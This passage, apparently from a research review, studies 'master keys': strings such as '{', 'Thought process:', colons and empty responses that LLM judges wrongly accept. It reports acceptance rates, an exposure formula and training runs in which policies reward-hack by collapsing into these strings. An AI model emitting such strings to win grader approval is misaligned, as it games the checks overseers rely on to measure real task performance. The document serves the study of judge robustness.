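The November 2026 audit by Lyu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence against widely shared keys. They sorted empty responses into 14 families, 13 from the test by Huang and colleagues and one for reasoning openers. They then tried one string from each family on seven open judges. The table gives acceptance rates in per cent for the two best-known strings on five of those judges and on Qwen3.8-27B, which they audited separately.

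| Judge | { | Thought process: |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13 | 37 |
| The verifier fine-tuned from it | 63 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 |

Apart from the two strings in the table, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted no string more than 0.6% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none more than 0.4% of the time. Even judges from the same developer can therefore have very different keys.

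Huang and colleagues found similar differences within a single generation of models. Qwen2.5-14B accepted short verdicts wrapped in web-page markup 16.4% of the time and never accepted unsupported explanations. Qwen2.5-32B accepted the wrapped verdicts 1.9% of the time and the explanations 16.6% of the time. These two models had much the same training, so shared text and training habits cannot determine every key.

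The grading format might partly explain why "{" works on several of these judges. They are prompted to put the verdict inside a LaTeX box, which is written with curly brackets, so a lone bracket may look like part of an answer. But Qwen3.8-27B had the same prompt as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and never accepted "{", so the format alone is not enough.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B is encouraging for the known master keys, but a search like the one by Li and colleagues might still find new strings that the model accepts. All 14 strings tested come from research on earlier judges, and the prompt left out the question, which makes some judges stricter. Both groups tested only open models, so their results do not show whether the 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept any of these strings.

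### Why policies find some keys and miss others

Researchers usually notice a master key when a policy exploits it during training. A string earns rewards only if the policy already writes it sometimes and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, $N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$, combines these two conditions.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. It produces an opener in 2% of them, and the judge accepts the opener 60% of the time. It produces a lone colon in 0.1%, and the judge accepts the colon 90% of the time. The exposures are

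$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 \approx 0.23 .$$

The opener earns about 13 times as many rewards per step, although the judge is more easily fooled by the colon. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula for the step $t$ at which exploitation begins in runs where it occurred, given the exposure $x$:

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x .$$

It predicts that the opener takes over after about 90 steps and the colon alone after roughly 1,300. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers ran only 300 steps.

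A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy almost never wrote the strings naturally, so to test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned it to write them more often. They used 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by strings from the 14 families. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every family was rare in one version and common in another. They kept the judges the same, which let them separate the effects of how often the policy writes a string and how often the judge accepts it.

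Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three versions of the policy, and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on the hard set, and three were controls that used a policy fine-tuned without any of the strings. The researchers counted a family as exploited when wrong but accepted responses from that family rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

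They also ran two smaller experiments, recording their predictions beforehand. In one, a rule blocked a string that would otherwise have been a favourite. In the other, they seeded only two families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which family would be exploited first.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False positive rate alone | Frequency alone |
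|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One string blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two families seeded | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The single factors scored low in the smaller experiments partly because the researchers chose those experiments so that the measures would disagree. The main runs are a fairer comparison. In five of them, the first family exploited had the highest product of false positive rate and frequency, but not the highest value of either.

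Exposure does not determine everything. No family was exploited on the easy problems, even at exposures as high as 9.4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted response gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}} .$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of the responses early in training, which gives an accepted empty response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted nearly 65%, which gives it an advantage of about 0.7. An empty response therefore gains much less when most real answers also earn a reward.

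A policy can switch from one master key to another during training. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of its responses before training and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The bracket took over first, at step 40. But the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, 86% of the time compared with 69%, and by step 300 that phrase had replaced the bracket. A researcher who examined only the final policy would have missed the first key.

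### What the known keys are a sample of

Reasoning openers may be the best-known master keys because language models often write them, rather than because judges are most easily fooled by them. For example, the judge in the run that collapsed into "Thought process:" accepted a colon almost as often as that phrase on three of the five benchmarks, with differences of less than two percentage points. It accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." about as often as "Thought process:" on all five. Yet the policy ended up writing "Thought Process:" almost every time.

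Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the policy wrote these phrases before training. Elsewhere in the study, they prompted a model to "give your thought process" when answering questions. If the training prompt had similar wording, that would explain why the policy wrote that phrase so often.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy from the same pretrained model, but it found "{" and random characters instead, although their judge accepts "{" and "Thought process:" about equally often. The two training runs used different prompts and judges, but the policies' own tendencies probably explain part of the difference in the keys they found.

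A third set of runs led to a different key, the empty response. Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters against Qwen3-30B as the judge, using ten random seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K, without planting any strings. Eight of the 20 runs had at least 200 false positives. Across all the runs, 88% of false positives were empty responses, but this figure depends heavily on a few runs, since one run produced more than 40% of all false positives. In a typical collapse, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then shorter and shorter ones, and finally nothing. The judge usually accepted "Okay," too, but the policy could earn reward without finding it.

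A judge's weakness can also go unnoticed if the policy never writes a string that triggers it. The same small policy did not exploit Omni-Judge because it never wrote the chat markers that fool this judge. Omni-Judge rejected its empty and wrong responses. By contrast, General-Verifier accepted almost none of the strings that Li and colleagues had found on other models, but all five policies they trained against it collapsed. Those policies wrote unfinished solutions without an answer, and the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning. Huang and colleagues had used the same verifier with a stronger policy and a rule-based checker, and saw no exploitation.

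The main search by Li and colleagues does not depend on a policy, but it tries only text that a language model is likely to write, so it can miss other strings that fool a judge. They also used a gradient-based method that changes tokens directly to make YES more probable, and collected 70 three-token strings that fooled the judge Qwen2.5-7B. These strings have perplexities in the millions or higher, compared with 1 to 100 for strings from the main search. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices a model would face at each token, so a policy would practically never write these strings.

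Results for the ten known keys are mixed on whether judges are especially vulnerable to openers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." more often than any other key on GSM8K. On MATH, Claude 4 accepted a blank and a colon more often than any opener. A fairer test would be an exhaustive search like those used on scalar reward models, giving a generative judge every token in its vocabulary as a complete response to the same 100 questions. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this would take about 15 million one-word verdicts. If the judge accepted headings such as "Solution" much more often than unrelated words of similar frequency, it would be especially vulnerable to openers. If it accepted both at about the same rate, openers would be prominent among the known keys mainly because policies write them.
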